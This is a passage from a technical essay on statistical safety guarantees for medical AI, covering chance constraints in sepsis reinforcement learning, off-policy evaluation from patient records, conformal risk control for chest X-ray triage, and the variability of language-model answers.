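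Frequent mild lows and rare severe ones need different evidence. A glucose monitor can record every reading below 70 mg/dL, so a few weeks of real use provides a lot of data on mild lows, within the limits of the sensor's accuracy. Severe lows, in which the patient needs another person's help, are much less common. If 200 people use a system for six months (100 patient-years) and none has a severe low, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 severe lows per 100 patient-years. Showing that the rate is below 1 per 100 patient-years takes about 300 event-free patient-years, or more if a few vulnerable people account for most of the events.

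By 2018, according to O'Kelly and colleagues, more than 1,000 people with type 1 diabetes had modified their insulin delivery systems with unregulated open-source software, often because the original algorithms let their glucose go too high or too low. They reported better results than with standard care, but these reports were anecdotal, and people who can reprogram a medical device may also manage their diabetes unusually well. Their experience therefore can't establish how often other patients would have severe low blood sugar.

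## Learned sepsis treatment and safety over a whole course of care

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides antibiotics, doctors in intensive care give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues and can cause further organ failure. Doctors adjust the doses for days and the patient can deteriorate at any moment, so a safety requirement has to cover the whole course of treatment.

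*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, a June 2026 paper by Wang, Kawano and colleagues, requires software that learns to treat sepsis to keep the patient's state in a safe region from the start of treatment to the end with probability at least 1 − ε. (The paper writes this total tolerance as α and uses ε for the tolerance at a single check.) In the experiment, the safe region is a blood lactate level below 8.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Lactate rises when tissues receive too little oxygen. If R is the highest lactate level during the course and τ is 8.5, the requirement is the joint chance constraint P(R > τ) ≤ ε.

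### Learning a treatment policy

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by giving it a score, called a reward, for the results. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version for sepsis, which uses the records of 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions. Every four hours, the software receives a summary of the patient's measurements and chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible treatments. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

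A high expected reward does not guarantee sensible treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records received aggressive treatment and many died anyway, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which clinicians had hardly ever tried, above treatments with known bad results. The policies were also unstable. When the researchers repeated their sorting of patient states into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

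Wang and colleagues add the safety requirement and also let the software choose when to check the patient. At each check, it picks a treatment and how long to continue it, and it can make at most K checks.

### Why safe checks do not make a safe course

Limiting the probability of an unsafe state to 5% at each of eight checks still allows a risk of up to 40% over the whole course. If 5% of patients fail at each check and no patient fails twice, 40% fail at least once. If failures at different checks are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. It stays at 5% only if the same patients fail every time.

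Boole's inequality covers all of these cases. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so a designer can divide the total tolerance among the checks. Dividing 5% equally among the eight checks gives each 0.625%. If failures are independent, the total risk is then about 4.9%, close to the full tolerance. In sepsis, though, a patient who is in danger at one check is likely to be in danger at the next. If the same patients are in danger at every check, the total risk is only 0.625%, an eighth of the tolerance, and the policy is more cautious than it needs to be.

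The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams with the idea of allocating more of the tolerance where it helps most. If a patient's first two checks are the most dangerous, a designer could allow 2% at each of them and about 0.17% at each of the other six. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) applies the same rule to automatic controllers. However, optimising the shares together with everything else often makes the problem too hard to solve. According to *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), designers usually choose equal shares for this reason, and the method tends to be overcautious even with the best division.

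Dividing the risk tolerance among the checks still limits the risk only at the times of those checks. If lactate is 8.0 at one check, rises to 9.5 four hours later and returns to 8.0 by the next check, the patient passes both checks despite being unsafe between them.

### Tightening the limit at each check

Wang and colleagues solve both problems by making the limit at each check stricter than 8.5, which leaves a margin for what might happen before the next check. The argument for lactate has five steps.

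1. Find a bound on how much lactate can change in an interval of length t. Let b be the rate at which it is already changing, λ the rate at which a deviation grows by itself, W the total random disturbance during the interval and γ the patient's sensitivity to it. Lactate can then move by at most b(e^(λt) − 1)/λ + γe^(λt)W.
2. Choose a level w that W exceeds with probability at most q.
3. Put w in place of W in the bound. The result is the safety margin.
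4. At each check, require lactate plus the margin to be at most 8.5 with probability at least 1 − q.
5. Add up the ways to fail. In each interval, either the check fails or the disturbance exceeds w, so the probability of a breach is at most 2q. Over K intervals it is at most 2Kq, and setting q = ε/(2K) keeps the total within ε.

With eight checks and an illustrative total tolerance of 5%, q is 0.05/16, or 0.3125%.

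The size of w depends on what the designers know about the disturbance. If they know only its mean square, Markov's inequality gives

w = √( E[W²]/q ),

which is about 17.9 times the root-mean-square disturbance. The margin can be much smaller if W is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values become rare at least as quickly as under a normal distribution. Then

w = E[W] + σ√( 2 ln(1/q) ),

which is the mean plus about 3.4σ. For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation.

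In an invented example, a patient's eight checks are 12 hours apart, b is 0.1 mmol/L per hour, λ is 0.05 per hour, γ is 1, and W has a mean of 0.2 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L. The table adds a middle case that Wang and colleagues do not use, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which needs the mean and standard deviation but makes no assumption about the tail.

| What the designers know about W | w | Margin | Highest lactate allowed at a check |
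|---|---|---|---|
| Mean square | 4.0 | 8.9 | None |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Sub-Gaussian, with σ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

A margin based only on the mean square is larger than the limit itself, so every patient fails every check and no policy can satisfy the requirement. In less extreme cases, the software has to push lactate lower than necessary, which may mean giving more treatment than the patient needs or accepting a worse result elsewhere.

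More frequent checks reduce the margin. With 16 checks six hours apart, q halves, but lactate has less time to change. If the mean and standard deviation of W also halve, the mean-square method gives a margin of 4.5 and allows a lactate level of up to 4.0. Some of the margin comes from the theorem's use of the absolute value of λ, which treats a patient whose deviations shrink by themselves as one whose deviations grow.

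The sub-Gaussian margin is safe only if very large disturbances are as rare as the sub-Gaussian assumption requires. A sudden bleed or a second infection could cause a much larger change than weeks of ordinary measurements suggest.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Before trying a policy on patients, designers want to estimate how often it would break the limit. Hospital records contain outcomes only for the treatments that patients actually received, as Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. The usual solution is a form of the importance sampling that O'Kelly and colleagues applied to simulated nights. Each recorded stay receives the weight

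∏ (probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment) / (probability that clinicians choose it),

where the product runs over every decision in the stay. A stay counts for more if the new policy would probably have made the same choices. The weighted share of stays with a breach then estimates the new policy's exceedance probability.

Suppose the new policy always picks one treatment in each state, and clinicians picked the same one half of the time. Over eight decisions, about 0.4% of stays match the policy throughout, and the rest have a weight of zero. The stays in Gottesman and colleagues' data averaged 13 decisions, and at that length only about two of the 19,275 patients would match. Showing with 95% confidence that a single check meets a tolerance of 0.3125% would take 958 event-free cases.

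Gottesman and colleagues tested four reweighting methods on policies whose true values had to lie between −100 and 100. The unweighted versions, which do not rescale the weights to add up to 1, had variances many orders of magnitude larger than that range. Other methods use a model of patient outcomes, which adds the model's own errors. In this dataset, a policy that saved every patient would score about 50 with stays of the usual length. The model estimated that the learned policy would score 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays.

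The estimates are least reliable where clinicians rarely did what the policy proposes. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment from every critically ill patient. Clinicians almost never do this, so the stays of critically ill patients, which include most of the deaths, receive weights close to zero, and the policy appears to save lives. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), reweighted records from real patients suggested that giving no drugs at all might be better than both the clinicians' treatment and that of the AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018. The AI Clinician's developers had acknowledged the limitation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), writing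 that "little inference can be drawn" where the software and the clinicians differ.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee for learning from records rules out this problem by assuming that the records cover every course of treatment any candidate policy could produce, and that none of these courses is too rare. The guarantee also has a mathematical weakness, because in the appendix's formulas the permitted error in the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of records, which more than cancels the benefit of having more of them. The proof seems to add the errors where it should average them, so a corrected version may be possible.

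Pei and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping their policy close to what clinicians do. A language model trained on clinicians' decisions generates several candidate treatments, and a separate model selects the one with the best estimated long-term outcome. This produces fewer extreme weights than searching all 25 treatments for the highest estimate. They report that their policy has a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy on patients held out of training. But they acknowledge that a treatment can resemble clinicians' choices and still be rare in the records for patients in the same state.

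### Results on one simulated patient

Wang and colleagues did not test the reweighting in their experiment, because the software learned by treating a simulated patient. They fitted the simulator to the MIMIC-III records of one representative patient. Its equations describe how six measurements, including lactate, blood oxygen and urine output, respond to oxygen, fluids and vasopressors, and a neural network corrects the equations where they fit badly. A simulated course lasts 96 hours. Eight equally spaced checks come 12 hours apart, while flexible timing lets the software choose any interval from half an hour to 36 hours.

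The researchers compared four learning algorithms, two of which limit lactate during training. They trained one policy for each combination of algorithm and timing, then ran each policy 500 times with much more random noise than in training.

| Learning algorithm | Limits lactate in training | Safe runs, flexible timing | Safe runs, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (the main method) | Yes | 100% | 0.6% |
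| PCPO | Yes | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC | No | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO | No | 3.2% | 0.2% |

In this simulator, only the combination of flexible timing and a lactate limit kept the patient safe. By the rule of three, 500 safe runs are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. That is well below a 5% tolerance, but it applies only to one trained policy treating one simulated patient. The runs varied the noise but not the training, so retraining could produce a less safe policy. In separate tests with ten checks, CPO with flexible timing was almost perfectly safe with some lactate limits in training and less safe with others.

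The safety rate counts only breaches from hour 20 onwards, whereas the theorem covers the whole course. Starting later may be reasonable, because no policy can prevent a breach that exists at the start, and the researchers describe CPO as bringing lactate down below the limit, which suggests that lactate began above it. But a patient can die in the first 20 hours, so the requirement would also need to set a minimum rate at which lactate has to fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a rule of this kind for robots. When the probability of remaining safe over a coming period is too low, the robot has to raise it at a minimum rate.

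The margin in the experiment also differs from the one in the theorem. Wang and colleagues designed a method that learns the margin from records of how far a patient's state moved from one check to the next. They describe this method as a practical approximation. It can miss a rise in lactate that reverses before the second check, which the margin is supposed to cover. In training, the learned margin changed with the length of the interval and made the results unstable, so they replaced it with a constant. For eight checks, this lowered the limit from 8.5 to 2.9.

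Lactate averaged 6.2 under the successful policy, so the policy almost certainly didn't meet that stricter limit at every check. The theorem therefore does not explain the 100% safety rate. The policy may have kept lactate far enough below 8.5 in this patient to avoid crossing it. With equal spacing, CPO's average was 8.5, right at the limit, and almost every run crossed it at some point. So the contrast between 100% and 0.6% depends partly on where the limit is.

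A further test supports this reading. The researchers built simulators from groups of similar patients and tried PCPO and TRPO with both kinds of timing. All four combinations kept lactate below 8.5, including those with equal spacing and those trained without a lactate limit. Differences in safety appeared only when the researchers lowered the limit to 3.5.

The threshold of 8.5 is also hard to defend clinically, because a patient who spent three days at 8.4 would count as safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider a level above 2 abnormal and that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality.

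Lactate alone is also an incomplete measure of safety. PCPO with flexible timing was nearly as safe as CPO on the lactate limit, but it increased treatment in only 16% of the moments when the patient's oxygen or urine output was too low, compared with 88% for CPO. The simulator's equations may also favor fluids over vasopressors, because they allow vasopressors only to raise lactate and fluids only to lower it, although the neural network can offset this. In the runs with 12 checks, the CPO policies gave almost no vasopressors. That could be dangerous for a real patient, since doctors use these drugs to treat low blood pressure, which the simulator does not include.

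### Naming dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed the AI Clinician for this kind of danger in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four decisions that doctors should normally avoid, then counted how often clinicians and the software chose them in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Blood pressure here is the mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

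| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Data points with the condition | How often clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressors and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluids | 661 | 54% |
| Blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

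Clinicians made one of these decisions at 2.2% of all data points. The original AI Clinician recommended them about 6% less often. The difference was statistically significant for every decision except withholding fluids at low pressure, which had only 661 relevant data points. The researchers then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision, a value they found by trial and error. The retrained software recommended these decisions at 1.9% of data points, 12% below the clinicians' rate.

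The assessment set no tolerance ε and used clinicians as the standard. Like the penalty for toxicity in cancer trials, the 30-point penalty discourages the unwanted event without capping its probability. The 1.9% also depends on the denominator, because most data points come from patients with none of the four conditions. It is a rate per data point, not per course. If each of 13 decisions had an independent 1.9% chance of being dangerous, about 22% of courses would include at least one dangerous decision. The true share is probably lower, because dangerous decisions are likely to cluster in the same patients.

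Some of the clinicians' choices may have been right. Festor and colleagues found that patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill in other ways. The data probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, and patients with brain haemorrhages who needed unusually high blood pressure. A strict ban on the four decisions would therefore need exceptions. Doctors also disagree on where low or high blood pressure begins, so the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs.

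A major advantage of counting named decisions over reweighting outcomes is that researchers can see what the software recommends for every recorded patient state without estimating what would have happened to the patient. They can also explain a failure to a doctor in a sentence, which is harder with a breach of a mathematical safety region. But the recorded states are those that patients reached under clinicians' care. If the software gave less fluid from the beginning, its patients might have low blood pressure more often, and its rate of dangerous decisions could then be higher than the rate calculated from the records.

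## Chest X-ray triage with a bound on wrong automatic decisions

Researchers can test X-ray software more directly than a sepsis policy, because the software's decision does not change what the image shows. If an expert has read the image, they can count the software's wrong decisions without estimating how a different treatment would have turned out. *CRC-Router*, a September 2026 paper, uses such counts to limit how often software decides whether a finding is present on its own and gets it wrong.

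For each of 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, a classifier predicts whether the finding is present. The router either accepts the prediction without further review or escalates it to a clinician or a stronger model. Let R be the true share of all images on which the router accepts a wrong prediction for a given finding. The user sets a limit τ on R, and the router accepts as many predictions as it can within that limit. All experiments use τ = 5%, and the paper gives no clinical reason for that figure.

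### Estimating which predictions are wrong

A classifier's own confidence is an incomplete guide, because neural networks can be almost certain about images unlike any in their training data. The router therefore uses a committee of five classifiers and calculates five numbers for each finding:

- the committee's average probability that the finding is present
- the entropy of that average, which is highest at 50%
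- the variance of the five probabilities, which measures disagreement
- the average of the members' own entropies, which is high when each member is unsure
- the image's distance from the training images on 24 simple features, such as brightness and texture.

If all five members give a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the variance is zero. If they give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is large. Agreement at 50% suggests an ambiguous image, while disagreement suggests that the classifiers have learned different things from limited data.

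A small neural network for each finding turns the five numbers into an estimated probability that the prediction is wrong. The researchers removed one number at a time and retrained the networks. Removing the average probability reduced the share of predictions the router could accept at the same limit by 6.2 percentage points. Removing the disagreement measure reduced it by 3.1 points, and removing any one of the other three reduced it by about one point.

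The limit holds even if these estimates are inaccurate, because a separate step sets the cut-off by counting actual errors. Poor estimates make the router escalate more cases.

### Conformal risk control

The router accepts a prediction if its estimated probability of error is at most a cut-off c. It sets c using the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which needs a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training.

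1. Start with a cut-off so strict that the router accepts nothing, and loosen it gradually.
2. At each cut-off, count the calibration cases in which the router accepts a wrong prediction. Call this number k.
3. Add one imaginary case that the router also accepts wrongly, which gives a rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Use the loosest cut-off at which this rate is no higher than τ.

With 500 calibration cases and a 2% limit, (k + 1)/501 can be at most 0.02, so the method permits nine errors.

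The imaginary case stands in for the next patient. Someone who already knew the right answer for that patient, as well as for the n calibration cases, could choose the loosest cut-off that gives wrong acceptances in at most a fraction τ of all n + 1 cases. If the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the probability of a wrong acceptance for that patient is then at most τ. The real procedure doesn't have the next patient's answer, so it counts the imaginary case as a wrong acceptance, which makes its cut-off at least as strict. A stricter cut-off can only remove wrong acceptances, so the limit still holds.

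The assumption that the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases is called exchangeability. Formally, reordering the cases must not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but last year's patients and a new patient imaged on a new scanner may not. The proof assumes nothing else about the images, and it holds however accurate the classifier is.

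### Results on public X-rays

The main experiment used NIH ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The researchers trained the classifiers on half of the images and tested the router on a quarter, about 28,000. They split the remaining quarter between the error-estimating networks and the calibration set, which had about 14,000 images. Rates in the table are averages over the 14 findings.

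| Method | Predictions accepted | Accepted and wrong | Findings within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 9.2% | 4 |
| Cut-off on the classifier's probability | 91.0% | 4.5% | 7 |
| Cut-off on committee disagreement | 91.1% | 6.5% | 7 |
| Conformal prediction | 91.1% | 4.7% | 10 |
| CRC-Router | 91.3% | 3.9% | 13 |

The router escalated 8.7% of predictions to clinicians and cut the average error rate by more than half. The finding was 1.5 to 7 times as common in the escalated cases as in the images overall.

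The last column overstates the router's advantage, though. The researchers calibrated the router to a 5% limit for each finding, but set the other methods' cut-offs to match the router's overall acceptance rate. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, emphysema and hernia, accepting every prediction already met the limit, so the router accepted nearly all of them and removed almost no errors. Its error rate for an enlarged heart was 3.8%, compared with 1.1% to 1.5% for the three other methods.

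The one failure was pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which can be an emergency, with a rate of 5.9%. Conformal risk control should bring the average rate to just under the limit whenever the limit forces some escalation. With this many images, most results should fall within about half a point of 5% if the images are independent. The rates for the ten findings that needed escalation varied more, from 3.5% to 5.9%, which may be because repeated X-rays of the same patients are not independent.

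The rates also look less reassuring per patient, because the 14 rates add up to about 55 wrong automatic decisions per 100 images. The 5% limit would have allowed 70. The workload is uncertain too, because it depends on how much the escalations overlap. The ten findings with real escalation had an average rate of about 12%. A clinician would have to look at about 12% of X-rays if the escalations all fell on the same images, but almost three quarters if they were independent. A hospital would want a joint limit on the probability of any wrong automatic decision in an image, as well as the 14 separate limits.

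The published rates combine missed findings with false alarms. If a finding appears on 1% of images, software that always answers "absent" would miss every case, yet its 1% error rate would be well within the limit.

### Errors among accepted predictions

The router's limit applies to the share of all images whose predictions are accepted but wrong. If the router accepts 10% of images, a 2% limit allows errors in up to 20% of the accepted ones. A hospital can use this joint rate to estimate its total number of wrong automatic decisions, but a doctor looking at one accepted result needs the conditional rate, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

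The difference matters in the paper's second experiment, which added the router to MedRAX, an AI agent that uses a language model and specialised tools to interpret chest X-rays. MedRAX normally chooses which findings to escalate. The experiment used the NIH images and CheXpert, another public collection. The values in the last column are approximate because they are the average joint rate divided by the average acceptance rate.

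| Images | System | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | MedRAX alone | 62.9% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| NIH | MedRAX with the router | 81.5% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| NIH | MedRAX with the router and committee | 91.3% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| CheXpert | MedRAX alone | 65.6% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| CheXpert | MedRAX with the router | 68.4% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

On CheXpert, the router brought the average joint rate below 5%, but about 6.7% of accepted predictions were wrong. The router also raised the joint rate for some findings. For pneumonia, it went from 1.4% to 6.3%, probably because the router accepted more predictions. A router that maximises acceptance will tend to use the whole error allowance, even where the earlier system made fewer errors.

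Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, limit the conditional error rate separately for patients ruled in and patients ruled out. Their safety-aware ROC method sets two cut-offs on a classifier's risk score. Software may rule the disease in above the higher cut-off if at least a chosen share of those patients have it, and rule it out below the lower cut-off if at least a chosen share don't. Everyone in between goes to a human reader. Requiring that 99% of ruled-out patients not have the disease, for example, limits errors among them to 1%.

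Researchers compared two FDA-cleared mammography programs on 1,000 cases. The first did better on the usual overall measure, the area under the ROC curve, with 0.928 against 0.882. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than one without. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers, the first program could rule out only 167 cases and the second 290. The order reversed because the number of cases a program can rule out under this requirement depends only on how many score below the lowest-scoring cancer.

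The method guarantees the perfect record by placing the cut-off just below the score at which it would first miss a cancer. With no missed cancers in 1,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on the share of all patients who have cancer and are ruled out is about 0.3%. The second program ruled out 29% of patients, so at that bound about 1% of the patients it ruled out would have cancer. Ruling patients out at random would do equally well in a population where 1% have cancer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs depend on sparse data at the extremes of the score and that both limits vary with how common the disease is. They suggest that later versions could set the cut-offs with conformal risk control.

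However, conformal risk control cannot limit the conditional rate directly, because its proof requires that a stricter cut-off never makes the error rate worse. If a router accepts only one prediction and it is wrong, the error rate is 100%. A looser cut-off that adds nine correct predictions lowers the rate to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise and fall like this, the procedure can miss its target by almost any amount.

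One proposed repair replaces each case's loss with its largest value at any stricter cut-off, but here it forces the router to escalate every case. Limiting the error rate among accepted predictions to τ means requiring an average score of zero or less, where an accepted wrong prediction scores 1 − τ, an accepted right one scores −τ and an escalated one scores 0. Every case scores 0 at the strictest cut-off, so the repair raises the score of each right prediction from −τ to 0. No negative scores are then left to offset the imaginary wrong case that the method adds to the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts the average loss instead of each case's loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

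*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the denominator, the number of accepted cases, which is itself random. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second cut-off that controls how many possible diagnoses the software lists for an accepted case. The software can then reduce errors by listing more diagnoses instead of escalating the case, but this helps only if a doctor can act on a list.

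*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) takes a more direct approach, using only the calibration cases accepted at each cut-off to test whether the error rate among accepted cases is below the limit. This works for any error rate, but showing with 95% confidence that at most 2% of accepted cases are wrong takes at least 149 accepted calibration cases, even if none is wrong. If the router accepts one case in ten, that requires about 1,490 calibration cases in total.

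### The guarantee for a hospital that calibrates once

Conformal risk control keeps R at or below τ on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this average is taken over both the next patient and the calibration data, so it includes all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn. A particular hospital draws only one set, and the resulting cut-off may be loose enough that R exceeds τ.

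In the example with 500 cases and a 2% limit, almost half of hospitals would deploy a rule with a true rate above 2%, and about one in twenty would deploy one with a rate above 3.1%. The method loosens the cut-off until just before the tenth error. A cut-off with a true rate of exactly 2% produces ten errors on average, but nine or fewer in 46% of calibration sets. In all of those sets, the method picks a looser cut-off, whose true rate is above 2%.

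Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, limit the probability of such a result:

P(R > τ) ≤ δ.

This is a chance constraint over calibration sets, so its tolerance is δ. The method computes an upper confidence bound on R at each cut-off and loosens the cut-off only while the bound stays below τ. For binary errors, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial calculation. A rule with a true error rate of 2% has a 2.8% chance of making at most four errors in 500 cases, and a 6.5% chance of making at most five. A 95% guarantee therefore permits four errors, compared with nine for the average guarantee. It also escalates more cases, because the deployed rule's true error rate averages about 1% instead of 2%.

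The figure of four applies to one rule chosen in advance. If a hospital tries many rules on the same 500 cases, each needs a stricter test, as the candidate settings in the insulin algorithm did. Learn then Test treats each rule as a hypothesis that the rule is unsafe, and rejects that hypothesis only on strong evidence. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of rules. With a total δ of 5% and a 2% limit on accepted-and-wrong predictions, it gives these figures:

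| Rules tried | δ for each rule | Errors permitted in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0 |

A hospital may then use any rule that passes, including the one that performs best on the same data.

The correction is often stricter than necessary. If the hospital fixes the order of the rules before seeing the calibration data, it can test each at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. An unsafe rule can pass only if the first unsafe rule in the sequence passes, which has at most a 5% chance. For the joint error rate, the rules have a natural order from strict to loose, and Bates and colleagues prove that no correction is needed, so the figure stays at four however many cut-offs the hospital tries. The hospital needs the correction when the rules have no natural order, for example when it compares several classifiers or adjusts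 several cut-offs together. Alternatively, it can choose one rule using separate data, as the Seldonian insulin algorithms usually do.

A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for thousands of patients needs the high-confidence guarantee, because its patients do not benefit if calibration happened to go better at other hospitals. The average guarantee could suit a company that calibrates separately at hundreds of hospitals and wants to limit the total number of errors, but the company should tell each hospital that its own error rate may well be above the limit.

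The choice between the average guarantee and the 95% guarantee matters less with more calibration data. With the 14,000 calibration images in the NIH experiment, a 5% limit permits an observed error rate of about 5.0% under the average guarantee and 4.7% under the 95% guarantee. The gap is much larger for a hospital with only a few hundred expert-labelled X-rays, and larger still if all 14 findings must meet their limits together. Dividing a δ of 5% equally among the findings leaves 0.36% for each, which permits only two errors per finding in 500 cases when the limit is 2%.

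### Changes in the patients

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future patients resemble those in the calibration set. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one with a stated probability. The lists met this target on test images from the same source as the calibration images, but missed it on images from a different source and when the researchers resampled the original images to change only the mix of diagnoses. The guarantee is an average over diagnoses, so the lists can meet the target despite poor results on one diagnosis, then miss it when that diagnosis becomes more common.

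A router's error rate can also exceed its limit when pneumonia becomes more common. In an invented example, a router wrongly accepts 20% of the images that show pneumonia and 1% of those that do not. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, its joint error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%, just within a 2% limit. If the share rises to 15% in winter, the rate almost doubles to 3.85%, even though the software and the appearance of the disease have not changed.

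"Conformal Risk Control" (Angelopoulos et al.) corrects for shifts of known size by weighting the calibration cases, as in importance sampling. Here, an image with pneumonia gets a weight of 15/5 = 3, and one without gets 85/95, or about 0.9. The imaginary case also gets the largest weight, 3. With 500 cases and a 2% limit, the weighted errors can then total at most about 7, and two missed pneumonias and one false alarm already total about 6.9. To apply the correction, the hospital has to know the new share of pneumonia patients, and their images have to look like those of earlier pneumonia patients.

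For any other kind of shift, the same paper adds a penalty to the limit, equal to the sum, over all calibration cases, of the statistical distance between each case's distribution and the new patient's. With 500 calibration cases, each at a distance of only 0.1%, the penalty is 50 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. If the new patient is independent of the calibration cases, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The cut-off is already fixed when that patient arrives, so the expected error rate can rise by at most the distance itself, 0.1 percentage points. However, this distance is hard to measure for X-rays from two scanners.

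The researchers trained new error-estimating networks on 2,000 CheXpert images and calibrated on another 2,000, so the experiment shows that the method can work after recalibration. It does not test whether a cut-off transfers to new patients. Studies of sepsis alerts have separately examined how much medical software varies among hospitals without recalibration.

A hospital may not notice that its router has become unsafe, because clinicians read only the escalated findings. To detect a rise in wrong acceptances, the hospital would have to have experts review a random sample of accepted predictions.

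### Errors in the labels

Calibration counts a prediction as wrong when it disagrees with the label. If the labels contain mistakes unrelated to the software's, some correct predictions count as errors and the router becomes more cautious than necessary. Mistakes shared by the labels and the software are more dangerous because they hide errors. Suppose the software accepts 500 predictions with nine recorded errors, but it and the experts missed the same ten small tumours. The recorded error rate is 1.8% and the true rate is 3.8%. More data with the same labels would not reveal the difference.

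This is a serious concern for the results on public X-rays. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, so the 5% limit applies to disagreement with those extracted labels. The CheXpert experiments left out labels marked as uncertain, which removes many of the hardest cases from both calibration and testing. A router in a hospital would still have to handle those cases.

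*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) proposes a way to calibrate with noisy labels and reports better results than earlier methods on several standard medical image datasets. This correction requires some knowledge of the label errors, which a hospital can get only by having experts check a sample.

Automatic labels can be worse for written reports than for single findings. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, asked radiologists to assess AI-written chest X-ray reports and separate errors with clinical consequences from minor ones. They found that automated judgements of whether a report was acceptable were "largely decoupled" from the radiologists' own. A router calibrated on such automated judgements could meet its limit on wrong decisions and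 still accept reports that a radiologist would consider dangerous.

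## Language models that answer medical questions

A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, whereas a classifier gives the same result every time it reads the same X-ray. The language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and usually picks each one at random from the likely continuations, so a patient who asks twice whether two medicines are safe together could get a right answer and then a wrong one. Patients also ask different questions, some much harder than others. A chance constraint therefore has to specify whether the probability covers repeated answers to one question, questions from different patients, or both.

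### Variation within a question and across questions

Like the two antibiotic dosing systems, two language models can have the same overall failure rate but spread their failures differently. Suppose each answers 1,000 questions and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time (the figures are invented). The first fails 1% of the time on every question. The second fails 95% of the time on ten questions, perhaps because they all concern one drug, and 0.05% of the time on the other 990. A patient who asks the second model about that drug will almost certainly get a harmful answer, and will usually get another if they ask again.

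Asking each question once can't distinguish these two models, because both fail about ten times. Asking each question twice usually can, because the second model fails about nine questions both times, while the first has only about a 10% chance of failing even one question both times.

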